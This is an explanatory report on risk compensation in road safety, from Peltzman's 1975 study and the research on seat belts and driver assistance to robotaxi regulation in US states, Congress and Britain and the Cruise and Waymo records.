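Keeler (1993), in *Highway Safety, Economic Behavior, and Driving Environment*, traces the idea to a 1970 article by Lester Lave and W. E. Weber and credits Peltzman with working it out more fully. It treats careful driving as a choice. Driving faster saves time but raises the risk of a crash, so a driver speeds up until the time saved by going any faster would no longer outweigh the extra expected harm. A collapsible steering column reduces that harm, so the driver chooses to go faster.

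This model predicts more crashes, each less harmful to the people inside the cars. Pedestrians should be worse off, because they meet more out-of-control cars and the steering column doesn't protect them. But the model doesn't predict how much faster people will drive. That depends on how much they value their time and how steeply the danger rises with speed, so Peltzman had to look for the answer in death records.

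The engineering studies Peltzman reviewed implied that annual highway deaths would have been 20 percent higher without the required devices. To test this, he estimated how the death rate had varied up to 1965 with factors such as income, alcohol consumption, speed and the number of young drivers. He projected that relationship forward to estimate the death rate without the standards, then compared it with the actual rate. *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (Peltzman, 1975) reported that the two rates were about the same and that the offset was "virtually complete." Fewer people had died inside cars, but more pedestrians had died and there were more non-fatal accidents.

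In a sentence reprinted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), Peltzman said he was most confident in his result that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate." He was milder in a longer study for AEI, *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman, 1975), where he described the evidence as broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking. Some increase is easy to believe, but it is a much stronger claim that the increase was large enough to cancel all the benefit.

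### How much worse driving would have to get

The number of deaths in cars is the number of crashes multiplied by the chance of dying in one. Suppose a device cuts that chance by a fraction *e*, and drivers who feel safer have a fraction *c* more crashes. Deaths then fall to (1 − *e*) × (1 + *c*) of their old level, and the offset, the share of the expected benefit that disappears, is:

offset = *c* × (1 − *e*) ÷ *e*

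If a device cuts the chance of death per crash by 40 percent and drivers do not change, 100 deaths become 60. If drivers have 10 percent more crashes, 100 deaths become 66, so the device saves 34 lives instead of 40 and the offset is 15 percent. Crashes would have to rise by 67 percent to cancel the gain completely, because 0.6 × 1.67 is about 1.

It takes much less to cancel a weaker device:

| Cut in chance of death per crash | Offset if crashes rise 10 percent | Rise in crashes that cancels the whole gain |
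|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 11% |
| 20% | 40% | 25% |
| 40% | 15% | 67% |
| 50% | 10% | 100% |

Peltzman's 20 percent figure implies that the standards should have cut deaths by about 17 percent, so a 20 percent rise in crashes would have cancelled the gain. It would be surprising, but not absurd, if American drivers had become that much more dangerous in a few years.

The table leaves out people on foot. If 80 of every 100 deaths are inside cars and 20 are outside, the device that cuts the risk by 40 percent should save 32 lives. With 10 percent more crashes of every kind, deaths inside cars fall to 52.8 and deaths outside rise to 22. The device then saves about 25 lives instead of 32, an offset of 21 percent. Pedestrian deaths also help detect risk compensation, because seat belts and steering columns can affect pedestrians only through the way people drive. If drivers become less careful,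 more pedestrians should die.

### What the critics found in Peltzman's data

Leon Robertson, who had measured belt use in cars with the 1974 interlock, was among the first to recheck Peltzman's figures. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, Peltzman had found that deaths rose among motorcyclists as well as pedestrians. But Americans were buying many more motorcycles in those years, so more riders would have died however carefully people drove cars. Robertson (1977), in *A Critical Analysis of Peltzman's "The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation"*, objected that Peltzman had combined types of death that should be separate and used poor proxies for some of the influences on them. When Robertson allowed for motorcycles and dropped the proxies, he found with the same model that regulation had reduced deaths, with no effect on pedestrians.

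H. C. Joksch attacked the projection in *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (Joksch and Peltzman, 1976), which appeared with a reply from Peltzman. Joksch rebuilt the equations and found them too unstable to use for prediction. Peltzman had only about twenty yearly figures, from a period when incomes, speeds and the number of young drivers often rose together, so the data could not separate their effects well. This is a serious problem because Peltzman's estimate of what would have happened without the safety rules was a projection.

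Later economists had more years of data, and more of the cars on the road met the federal standards. Crandall and Graham's *Automobile Safety Regulation and Offsetting Behaviour* (1984) found some offsetting in the longer series, but the engineering benefits appeared to "swamp" it. Graham and Garber's *Evaluating the Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1984) showed that Peltzman's result was quite sensitive to reasonable changes in the model. They estimated that the standards saved tens of thousands of lives in the 1970s, roughly in line with Kahane's later figures. Garbacz's *A Note on Peltzman's Theory of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (1985) re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or no offset.

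These studies are less independent than they look, because they mostly analyse the same country over the same years. If reasonable changes to a model can raise the estimate from no lives saved to tens of thousands, other reasonable changes might move it part of the way back. The critics showed that Peltzman's data did not support complete offset, but they couldn't measure the true offset precisely with national totals.

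Peltzman more or less accepts this. In an interview with Chris Strong for Chicago Booth Review, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (2016), he called the paper "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. But he said his critics accept the basic theory and argue only about the size of the response in particular cases. He also said he had never advised anyone against wearing a seat belt.

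### Seat belt laws as a natural experiment

American states began to require people to wear seat belts in December 1984, starting with New York, and adopted their laws in different years. Economists could therefore compare states with and without a law, which was much better evidence than a national trend. Seat belts also suited the question of whether drivers cancel out safety gains, because drivers put them on themselves and can hardly fail to notice them.

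Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), used data on belt use and deaths in the 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. People buckle up more when driving is dangerous, so a state with icy roads may have both higher belt use and more deaths. To avoid this bias, they compared each state with itself over time, adjusted for national changes in each year, and used only the changes in belt use that the laws could explain. This method works if the timing of the laws was unrelated to deaths. Cohen and Einav argue that it was, because a bill's progress depended on whether the governor's agenda left room for it, and they found no sign that deaths had been rising before states acted.

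Each step changed the answer:

| Method | Effect of 10 percent more belt use on deaths inside cars | Effect on deaths outside cars |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison that includes differences between states | +1.1% | +1.6% |
| Each state compared with itself | −0.5% | −1.2% |
| Only changes in belt use due to the laws | −1.3% | −0.4% (could be zero) |

With the crudest method, seat belts appear to increase deaths both inside and outside the car, but this pattern disappears when the comparison is made within states. Some earlier economists had found the pattern and taken it as proof of Peltzman's theory. By the early 1990s they included Garbacz, who had found little or no offset in 1985.

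Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a seat belt (primary enforcement) raised belt use by about 22 percentage points. Laws that let police issue a fine only after stopping the driver for something else (secondary enforcement) raised it by about 11 points. Each extra point saved about 136 lives a year. Cohen and Einav found no significant effect on pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, or on the number of accidents in the 17 states with data.

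In one version of the estimates, deaths outside the car rose by 13 percent of the number of deaths avoided inside it, with a margin of error running from a small fall to a rise of about 40 percent. The increase is not statistically significant, but the results are compatible with a modest offset. They do rule out anything close to complete cancellation through pedestrian deaths.

The size of the benefit may also show some offset. The government expected 5,536 fewer deaths a year if belt use rose from 68 to 90 percent, while Cohen and Einav expected only 1,500 to 3,000. If risk compensation explained the whole gap, it would have offset 46 to 73 percent of the expected benefit. Cohen and Einav blame the government's method, which used belt use among drivers in fatal crashes in one part of the calculation and belt use in ordinary traffic in another. People who buckle up only because of a law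 may also differ from those who already did. The gap is a reason to distrust the official forecast, but it doesn't show that belted drivers became reckless.

In one version of Cohen and Einav's model, however, deaths outside cars rose by about 9 percent in states that adopted primary enforcement from the start. They could not explain the increase, but thought it was probably not caused by drivers responding to belts, because it disappeared in another version of the model and did not match their results on belt use.

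Two decades later, *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated the study and extended the data to 2019, which added 21 states that moved from secondary to primary enforcement. It also used a newer statistical method, because the older one can give misleading results when a law's effect grows over time or differs between states. Primary laws still reduced deaths inside cars by 5 to 9 percent. The effect of secondary laws was smaller and depended on the method. The puzzling rise in deaths outside cars was no longer statistically significant with data through 2019.

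Most of their other tests found no change in deaths outside the car either. But when Anderson and colleagues gave populous states more weight, three of four versions showed more of these deaths after states upgraded from secondary to primary enforcement. They call this consistent with risk compensation. It is the best evidence for Peltzman in the recent work on belts, though it is unclear why it appears mainly in the big states.

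### Do people have a fixed level of risk?

The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further than Peltzman. Under his theory of risk homeostasis, people have a target level of risk per hour and adjust their behaviour until they return to it, much as a thermostat returns a room to a set temperature. Risk compensation can offset all, part or none of a safety gain, but homeostasis implies that people fully offset the gain from any safety measure that doesn't change their target.

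Much of the evidence on both theories is in Science Serving Society's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), a chapter by the physicist Leonard Evans, who thought Wilde's theory deserved about as much debate as a flat earth. The strongest evidence for Wilde's theory is a trial with Munich taxis. Researchers randomly gave drivers cars with or without anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking so that the driver can still steer. This kept cautious drivers from choosing the safer cars, a problem that spoils most such comparisons. An analysis of German crash records had predicted that anti-lock brakes could prevent 10 to 15 percent of severe crashes. In the trial, some kinds of crash became less common and others more common, and the total did not change. The drivers with anti-lock brakes seemed to take more chances on snow and ice.

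This looks like homeostasis, but the extra crashes were less severe than the ones the brakes prevented, so total harm probably fell. An 11 percent rise in crashes is also enough to cancel a 10 percent safety gain, so a small change in driving could produce the result without drivers aiming for a fixed level of risk. Taxi drivers are also paid for trips, and may have more reason than most people to use better brakes to make quicker trips.

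The opposite case occurred in Sweden on 3 September 1967, when the whole country switched from driving on the left to the right. Planners expected more accidents, at least at first, but deaths fell substantially, as they did when Iceland switched. Drivers who felt unsure of themselves evidently took enough extra care to more than make up for the confusion. Swedish deaths then climbed most of the way back within about two years.

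Wilde's supporters can cite the return to the old death rate as evidence for his thermostat theory. Peltzman's theory explains it just as well, since drivers who got used to the right-hand side no longer had a reason to be so careful. The initial fall is harder to explain with either theory, because drivers who simply compensated for a new danger should have ended up somewhere near the old death rate, not well below it. Drivers may have overestimated the danger, and the government had also run an enormous publicity campaign and temporarily lowered speed limits, so Sweden isn't a clean test of either theory.

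Long-run figures are stronger evidence against homeostasis. Evans notes that the American death rate per mile was about ten times as high in 1921 as in 1988. To keep their risk per hour constant, drivers would have had to raise their average speed about tenfold. Wilde could reply that their target level of risk fell as people became richer and expected to live longer. But nobody can observe the target, and if it can move whenever the death rate moves, no death rate could disprove the theory.

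### Drivers respond to what they can feel

Evans proposed a more useful pattern, in which drivers respond to changes they notice in ordinary driving, such as better brakes, tyres or acceleration, but not to a steel beam hidden in the door. They also respond little to belts, which they notice but which matter only in a crash, and most people hardly think about crashes when they choose a speed. From the evidence available in 1991, Evans estimated the offset for compulsory belts at between 10 percent and minus 20 percent. A negative offset would mean that buckling up made people slightly more careful, perhaps by reminding them that they could crash.

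In experiments, drivers do respond to changes they can feel. Swedish drivers with studded tyres took a curve faster than drivers without them, but not fast enough to use up all the extra grip. In another test, Evans and a colleague asked drivers in a stationary car to judge the last moment at which they would cross in front of an approaching car. When the stationary car was made to accelerate faster, drivers gained half a second but accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter, which offset about three quarters of the gain. The roads were closed to the public, though, and people may take chances in a test that they wouldn't take in ordinary traffic.

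Pedestrians can compensate as well. A five-year study compared 400 painted crossings with 400 unpainted ones. Drivers hit 177 people on the painted crossings and 31 on the others. More people used the painted crossings, but the rate per person crossing was still about twice as high there. The paint apparently made pedestrians feel safer without making drivers more careful.

### Driver assistance and attention

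Some modern driver-assistance systems step in only in an emergency, while others take over part of the driving all the time. Drivers feel no effect from automatic emergency braking on an ordinary trip. Adaptive cruise control holds a chosen speed and keeps a distance from the car ahead, and engineers call its combination with continuous lane centring partial automation. If Evans was right, drivers should adapt much more to partial automation than to emergency braking.

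Some drivers adapt by driving faster. Bellon (2021) reported an IIHS study that linked driver assistance to more speeding. The researchers estimated the added crash risk from a statistical model, not from actual crashes, and acknowledged that the systems' quicker reactions might offset it. *Mitigating Undesirable Emergent Behavior Arising Between Driver and Semi-Automated Vehicle* (2020) describes a system that applied forces to the steering wheel to guide drivers along their lane. Drivers began to speed, which cancelled the safety benefit. When the researchers weakened the guidance above the speed limit, drivers settled at around the limit and kept the benefit.

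Peltzman's model is mostly about speed, but driver assistance also changes how much attention drivers pay. IIHS's *Drivers Let Their Focus Slip as They Get Used to Partial Automation* describes a month-long study of 20 volunteers in Massachusetts. Ten drove a Land Rover with adaptive cruise control, and ten drove a Volvo that could also steer itself within the lane. Late in the trial, the Volvo drivers were more likely to look away or use their hands for something else when using partial automation than when driving unassisted, according to Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues in *Behavior Change Associated with Using Partial Automation Among Three Samples of Drivers* (2025). That paper follows three groups of drivers over four weeks to see how such habits develop.

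Reminders to pay attention may not solve the problem. According to IIHS's *Drivers Quickly Learn to Skirt Limits Set by Partial Automation Systems* (2024), drivers were much more likely to check their phones or eat when using Volvo's system than when driving unassisted, and some learned to do so without breaking the system's rules. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said that people trained to think that attention means "nudging the steering wheel every few seconds" will do that. People may also rely too much on AI systems that are usually right.

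Volunteers who know they are being recorded probably behave better than usual, so these studies may understate how often people look away. The car's design also seems to matter. In a survey reported in IIHS's *Partial Automation That Allows Some Manual Steering May Help Keep Drivers Engaged*, drivers whose systems let them make small steering corrections were 40 to 48 percent less likely than others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. Their answers may not match how they drive, and buyers of different makes may differ in other ways.

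Speed and inattention can also go together. IIHS's *Drivers Use Their Cellphones More When Speeding, Telematics Data Show* (2026) reports, based on data from safe-driving apps, that drivers in free-flowing traffic handled their phones more the further they exceeded the limit. The study was about drivers in general, not automation, but it contradicts the belief that people mainly use phones at low speeds. A system that encourages speeding and makes it easier to look away could therefore add to two risks that already occur together.

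Insurance claims are a rough measure of the net effect. The Highway Loss Data Institute, a research group affiliated with IIHS, has found in several studies that features that warn the driver or intervene in an emergency reduce claims. IIHS and the institute found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, although adaptive cruise control, one of its parts, is associated with longer following distances. Drivers use partial automation only occasionally, so any benefit would be hard to detect.

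Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, are more optimistic. They cite their own 2025 work with a colleague as credible evidence that even low levels of automation reduce accidents and deaths. This could be consistent with the insurance data, since the benefit in these cars may come from emergency braking.

### Safer cars and more driving

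Most of these studies measure deaths per mile or behaviour during a trip, but someone who trusts a car may also make more trips. Maheshri and Winston point out that researchers usually ignore the decisions people make before they set off about where and when to drive, and in which car. Anderson and colleagues mention that drivers might respond to seat belts by taking more dangerous routes or driving in worse weather.

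Suppose a system cuts deaths per mile by 20 percent and its owners drive 10 percent more miles. Total deaths fall by only 12 percent, so the extra driving offsets 40 percent of the expected reduction, even though nobody drives less carefully. The owners benefit from the extra trips, but pedestrians meet more cars, and more of them die if the system does nothing to protect them.

The brakes story also predicts more driving, so if it is right, added traffic offset part of the benefit of safety rules. Cohen and Einav would have missed this effect because they measured deaths per mile and held miles constant. There is little direct evidence that belts or airbags led people to drive further.

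Offset is therefore not always a policy failure. A driver who uses better brakes to get home sooner has gained something an economist would count as a benefit. The objection is that some of the harm falls on people outside the car, so a low offset for those inside can't settle whether the public should tolerate cars.

### Which findings have held up

The best-replicated result is that primary belt laws reduce deaths inside cars. Economists have found this with different methods, in data that now cover 37 years. The finding that the standards of the 1960s saved lives on balance is nearly as secure, since Crandall, Graham, Garber, Garbacz and Robertson all reached it, though from overlapping data.

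It is also well established that drivers respond to some safety measures. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, a study of airbags and anti-lock brakes from the mid-2000s, found that most earlier tests had detected some offsetting. It argued for data on individual drivers, because national or state averages don't show who buys the safer cars. Winston, who worked on that study, has since come to doubt the most common individual data, police accident reports, because they leave out every crash that a careful driver or good brakes prevented. Kahane's method has the same limitation because it starts from recorded deaths.

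Evidence for complete cancellation is weak outside unusual groups of drivers. One such group is racing drivers. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* finds that safety changes in Formula One from 1963 to 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Racing drivers know their cars very well and have to drive as close to the car's limits as they can to win, while a commuter with a new airbag has much less reason to do so.

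The Munich result on anti-lock brakes comes from a single randomised trial, and the evidence on partial automation comes largely from small groups of volunteers and one family of research institutes. Researchers have repeatedly seen drivers' attention slip but have not yet shown how many crashes this causes.

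## Self-driving cars under state and national rules

In the United States, the federal government regulates how manufacturers build cars, and the states decide who may drive and how. Partial automation fits this division because a licensed human is still responsible, even when their attention slips. In a fully driverless car, the manufacturer's software does the driving, so rules for products and rules for drivers both cover that software. Congress has not settled who should judge whether it drives well enough, and the states have given different answers. Driverless taxis, or robotaxis, are therefore a current test of whether strict safety rules slow the spread of an AI system.

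### Federal standards that assume a driver

Many federal standards are written for cars with a driver behind a steering wheel. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, avoids the problem by adding its equipment to ordinary cars and keeping the steering wheel and pedals. Amazon's Zoox builds a car with neither, so it needs an exemption.

A company with an exemption can put up to 2,500 non-compliant vehicles a year on the road for two years. According to Covington, Zoox applied for one in September 2025. It already had a more limited exemption that let it give rides but not charge for them. NHTSA (2026) granted it a commercial exemption from 31 July 2026, excusing it from parts of eight standards, including those on wipers, rear visibility and brakes. The agency concluded that the car was at least as safe overall as one that complied. It will control what the fleet may do through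 "Operational Authorizations", which it can widen as the technology matures.

Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) warns that an oversight scheme built around one company will favour that company. The concern is fair, but earlier applicants did worse. General Motors asked for exemptions for cars without steering wheels in 2018 and 2022 and never got a decision on either.

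Exemptions may matter less in future because NHTSA is rewriting the standards. Its 2026 proposals would drop requirements for wipers, defrosters and brake pedals in cars that no human will drive. *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes* (Carter, 2026) describes an October proposal on equipment for the same kind of car. The brake proposal keeps the stopping-distance test, but Covington points out that it leaves open whether the car brakes at the right moment.

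No federal standard covers that yet. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announces a three-year, $5 million project to gather data for a standard. In June 2026 the agency withdrew a voluntary oversight programme that the Biden administration had proposed, partly because few companies seemed likely to join. For now it relies on crash reports, investigations and recalls, and leaves the states to decide whether self-driving cars may operate.

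### Three states, three kinds of permission

California requires companies to get permission in stages. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a car may drive itself, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may charge passengers. The DMV tightened its rules in April 2026. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must drive 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it applies to launch. It must also submit a structured argument that its vehicles and operations are safe.

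Self-driving car companies in California must now report every crash, hard-braking events during testing, and each time a car gets stuck in traffic and needs rescuing. Until this year, companies with a full permit did not have to report crashes to the state, though federal rules required them to report to NHTSA. Since July 2026, police have also been able to send the manufacturer a notice when a car breaks a traffic law (Covington, 2026).

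Arizona asks for much less. In 2015 its governor invited companies to test there, and since 2018 the state has mainly required them to certify that their cars can obey traffic law and stop safely if the system fails. Texas passed a law in 2017 that barred cities from writing their own rules and required no state permit.

Texas has since become stricter. From 28 May 2026, TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* requires every commercial operator to hold a state authorisation. FOX 26 Houston's *Texas DMV launches authorization system for automated commercial vehicles* (2026) lists the conditions, which include a recording device and the ability to stop safely after a failure, but no minimum test mileage. The public first learned the size of Tesla's Texas robotaxi fleet on the day the rule took effect. Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026)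 counts 42 Tesla robotaxis, against 577 for Waymo.

### Who got robotaxis first

Waymo opened in 14 cities between 2020 and September 2026, according to Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. The table shows some of them, with fleet estimates by Bloomberg that Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, reproduces:

| City | Staged state permits | First public driverless service | Fleet, September 2026 |
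|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | No | October 2020 | over 500 |
| San Francisco | Yes | August 2023 | over 1,200 |
| Los Angeles | Yes | 2024 | over 900 |
| Austin | No | March 2025 | over 300 |
| Atlanta | No | June 2025 | over 200 |
| Miami | No | January 2026 | over 200 |
| Dallas | No | February 2026 | 100 |

Arizona's light rules probably helped Phoenix get robotaxis almost three years before San Francisco, though the city's wide, dry suburban streets helped too. But Texas had equally light rules, and Waymo reached Austin after both San Francisco and Los Angeles. California now has about 54 Waymo cars per million residents, Arizona about 66 and Texas about 18. California evidently attracted more cars than Texas despite its stricter rules because its rich, crowded cities had more demand.

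California's approval process has delayed driverless services by months. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, applied in November 2021 to run the state's first paid driverless service, and the CPUC approved it seven months later. Waymo's first approval took eight months, from December 2022 to August 2023, two of them because San Francisco officials asked for a postponement, according to the Los Angeles Times (2023). Approval of Waymo's latest expansion, to 18 counties, took six and a half months, from January to August 2026, according to the CPUC (2026).

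Waymo opened in San Diego about two and a half weeks after that approval, so it may well have been waiting for the permit. But it opened on the same day in Tampa, where it needed no such permit. Companies can also delay themselves for about as long as a CPUC review takes. In Dallas, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), the company admitted riders from a waiting list for nearly six months before it opened to everyone.

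Light rules brought in more companies. The City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles* lists Tesla, Waymo and Zoox as deployed in the city and three others as testing or mapping. Electrek (2026) reports that in California Tesla has only the kind of permit a limousine firm gets and keeps a human in the driver's seat. California's staged permits therefore seem to hold back companies that are behind more than they hold back the leader, but so far Tesla's 42 cars in Texas have added little to adoption.

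The estimated fleets total only about 3,700 vehicles, or roughly 0.01 per 1,000 Americans, a tenth of the figure for cars in 1900. But a robotaxi serves far more people than a private car. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 24 per vehicle per day based on the fleet estimates. Nearly half of the miles were driven without a passenger.

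Driverless taxis do not operate in places that have not permitted them. On 12 November 2026 a committee of the Washington, D.C., council voted down a bill to allow them (Bash, 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*). The final draft capped each operator at 200 vehicles and gave ride-hailing drivers the right to organise (Rogers, 2026, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*). Those terms suggest that jobs mattered as well as safety, much as hauliers and the railway had a stake in Graubünden's ban.

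### How Cruise lost its permit

Cruise was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco. In August 2023 the CPUC let both companies sell rides at all hours across the city. Within days, Cruise cars froze at intersections and blocked emergency crews, and one collided with a fire engine. The DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

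On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise showed regulators a video of the crash the next day. The DMV said the video it saw ended with the first stop, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole recording. A law firm hired by Cruise found that staff had meant to play the full video but had trouble with the internet connection. It also found that they never mentioned the dragging aloud, although many employees already knew about it. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

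The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company soon stopped driverless operations across the country. Its chief executive resigned in November. In 2024 Cruise paid NHTSA $1.5 million and, in a separate criminal case, admitted filing a false report. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxi work that December. A human driver caused the original collision, so Cruise might well have saved the business by giving a full account on the first day.

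### What Waymo's crash figures measure

Waymo publishes comparisons between its cars and human drivers. The method has three steps:

1. Waymo's researchers count the crashes that the company must report to NHTSA, whoever was at fault, and divide them by the miles driven without a human at the wheel.
2. They calculate a human rate from police records of passenger vehicles on similar roads in the same cities. They also adjust for the many minor injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.
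3. They compare crashes of the same severity.

Over its first 7.1 million miles, up to October 2023, Waymo had 0.6 injury crashes per million miles, about 80 percent fewer than the 2.8 for human drivers. A later study of 56.7 million miles found 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths and 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Pedestrians would therefore benefit a good deal, after decades in which federal vehicle standards did little to protect them.

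Waymo employees wrote these studies, and the human rate depends on the adjustments. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a different check that used insurance claims, which count only harm for which the driver is liable. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for injuries than human drivers. Only very large errors in the adjustments could explain gaps of this size in both kinds of data.

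Deaths are too rare to compare in the same way. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. At the national rate, human drivers would have had less than one fatal crash over that distance. Crash counts also leave out harm that involves no collision. In December 2025, Waymo cars stopped in the road in San Francisco because a power cut had turned off the traffic signals.

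### Whether removing Cruise protected Waymo

The DMV's decision ended Cruise's business but did not stop other companies from operating. The CPUC approved Waymo's expansion to Los Angeles in March 2024, five months after the collision. That year legislators gave emergency crews the power to clear robotaxis from an area and gave police a way to report the cars' traffic offences, but they did not halt the service. A regulator that can remove one firm has less reason to restrict them all, which is the most natural explanation of what happened in California.

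San Francisco's officials were still worried after Cruise had gone, and the city sued to overturn Waymo's permit. It lost, as Perkins Coie's *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion* explains. In July 2026 the city was taking complaints about traffic jams and stalled cars to Washington, according to DiFeliciantonio's *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (2026). Since April the DMV has been able to limit a company's fleet, area or hours, which may suit such complaints better than removing the company altogether.

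Arizona's experience complicates the case for crediting California's permit system. In March 2018 an Uber test car with an inattentive safety driver killed a pedestrian in Tempe. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing, while Waymo kept operating and launched its taxi service there nine months later. Arizona had very light rules, yet it also removed one firm and kept the other, so the power to remove a firm may matter more than the permit requirements. Waymo's better driving must have helped in both states.

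### Fear rises and falls

The American Automobile Association, which campaigned for federal registration before the First World War, has regularly asked Americans whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car:

| Survey | Afraid to ride |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| Late 2017 | 63% |
| April 2018, after the Uber death | 73% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| 2024, after the Cruise collision | 66% |
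| 2025 | 61% |

The later surveys let people answer that they were unsure, so the figures before and after 2020 are not strictly comparable. In 2025, only 13 percent said they would trust a self-driving car.

Fear rose by ten points after the Uber death but not after the Cruise collision. The DMV's response may have reassured people, or an injury may just have shocked them less than a death. The 13-point rise between 2022 and 2023 did not follow any major change in federal rules. The association linked it partly to crashes involving driver-assistance systems, which are different from self-driving cars.

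Local opinion changed much more. GrowSF, a San Francisco political group friendly to technology companies, found that support for robotaxis in the city rose from 44 percent in 2023 to 67 percent in July 2025. By then, residents had seen thousands of uneventful trips, and many had taken one. California had also removed Cruise, so the polls can't separate the effect of experience from the effect of regulation. But national fear barely fell while San Francisco's support rose, and direct experience explains that difference better than trust in regulators does. Prince Edward Island's farmers also got used to cars mostly by seeing them.

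Public toleration remains conditional. In February 2024 a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown set fire to an empty Waymo car.

### Did Congress delay a safer technology?

In 2017 Congress considered two bills, the SELF DRIVE Act and the AV START Act, that would have limited state rules on how driverless cars were built and greatly raised the cap on exemptions. The House passed the first, but the second failed in the Senate at the end of 2018. R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, by Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer, argues that many people died because the legislation failed, and blames safety advocates, unions, trial lawyers and insurers. It cites more than 278,000 road deaths from 2018 to 2024, but concedes that the bills would not have prevented all of them. Carney (2026), in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, blames current delays mostly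 on trial lawyers.

The number of deaths is a poor measure of how many lives the bills could have saved. To prevent one percent of those deaths, driverless cars would have had to replace more than 200 billion miles of human driving without killing anybody. That is over 3,000 times the distance Waymo drove in California in nearly three years. Even 100,000 robotaxis, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would prevent at most about 65 deaths a year.

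The bills also probably would not have put many more cars on the road. Waymo needed no exemption, and Arizona and Texas already allowed driverless cars. Frazier and Thierer stress that the bills left states "plenty of space" to regulate, but if so, the bills would not have let driverless cars into cities like Washington that withheld permission. Their case is stronger for cars like Zoox's, since a higher cap and a quicker process could have encouraged companies to build them sooner.

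The safety groups warned in 2017 that the public would become "crash test dummies." They objected to limiting state powers when there was no federal standard for automated driving to replace them. At the time, nobody had published a crash comparison over millions of driverless miles, and the Uber death came six months after the House vote. Waymo's record since then weakens the warning for Waymo, but not for every company. Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety against a new SELF DRIVE Act, still has "grave concerns" about the act's assertion of federal authority. He adds that without regulation, life-saving technology usually costs buyers extra.

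The new bill passed a House subcommittee 12 to 11 in February 2026, according to Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills*. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that Debbie Dingell, a Democratic co-sponsor, withdrew her support and voted no, but expects an eventual compromise. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* says the bill would stop states from banning the sale of an automated vehicle if its maker has prepared a safety case. It is less clear whether the bill would override a city's refusal to allow driverless taxis, because the wording concerns manufacture and sale.

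Rules for driverless lorries have got further, as part of a $580 billion transport bill that a House committee approved in May. They were still not law in mid-November, when Kea Wilson (2026) reported in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* that campaigners wanted the new Congress to abandon the whole bill. Safety groups say it would weaken lorry standards and speed up the spread of untested vehicles.

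### Britain's single national permit

Britain has passed a uniform national law, which Congress has failed to do. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government authorises a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive at least as safely as a careful and competent human. A named company is responsible for how the car drives, and the person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for the car's mistakes. The Act also provides for inspectors to investigate incidents, and lets the government suspend or withdraw an authorisation.

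Most of this depends on detailed regulations. In June 2025 ministers set a target of putting the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027, and brought forward a permit scheme for paid driverless pilots to spring 2026. Waymo announced that October that it would start a service in London in 2026, so the prospect of strict national rules did not deter it. But driverless taxis had been operating in Phoenix for more than three years when Parliament passed the Act.

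## What AI rules have done to AI use so far

Waymo had to wait months for its permits in California, but OpenAI needed nobody's permission to release ChatGPT in November 2022. The company's own figures show how fast its products spread:

| Date | OpenAI's users |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million a week |
| February 2025 | 400 million a week |
| October 2025 | 800 million a week |
| February 2026 | 900 million a week |
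| August 2026 | over 1 billion "active users" |
| September 2026 | 1.2 billion a week, all products |

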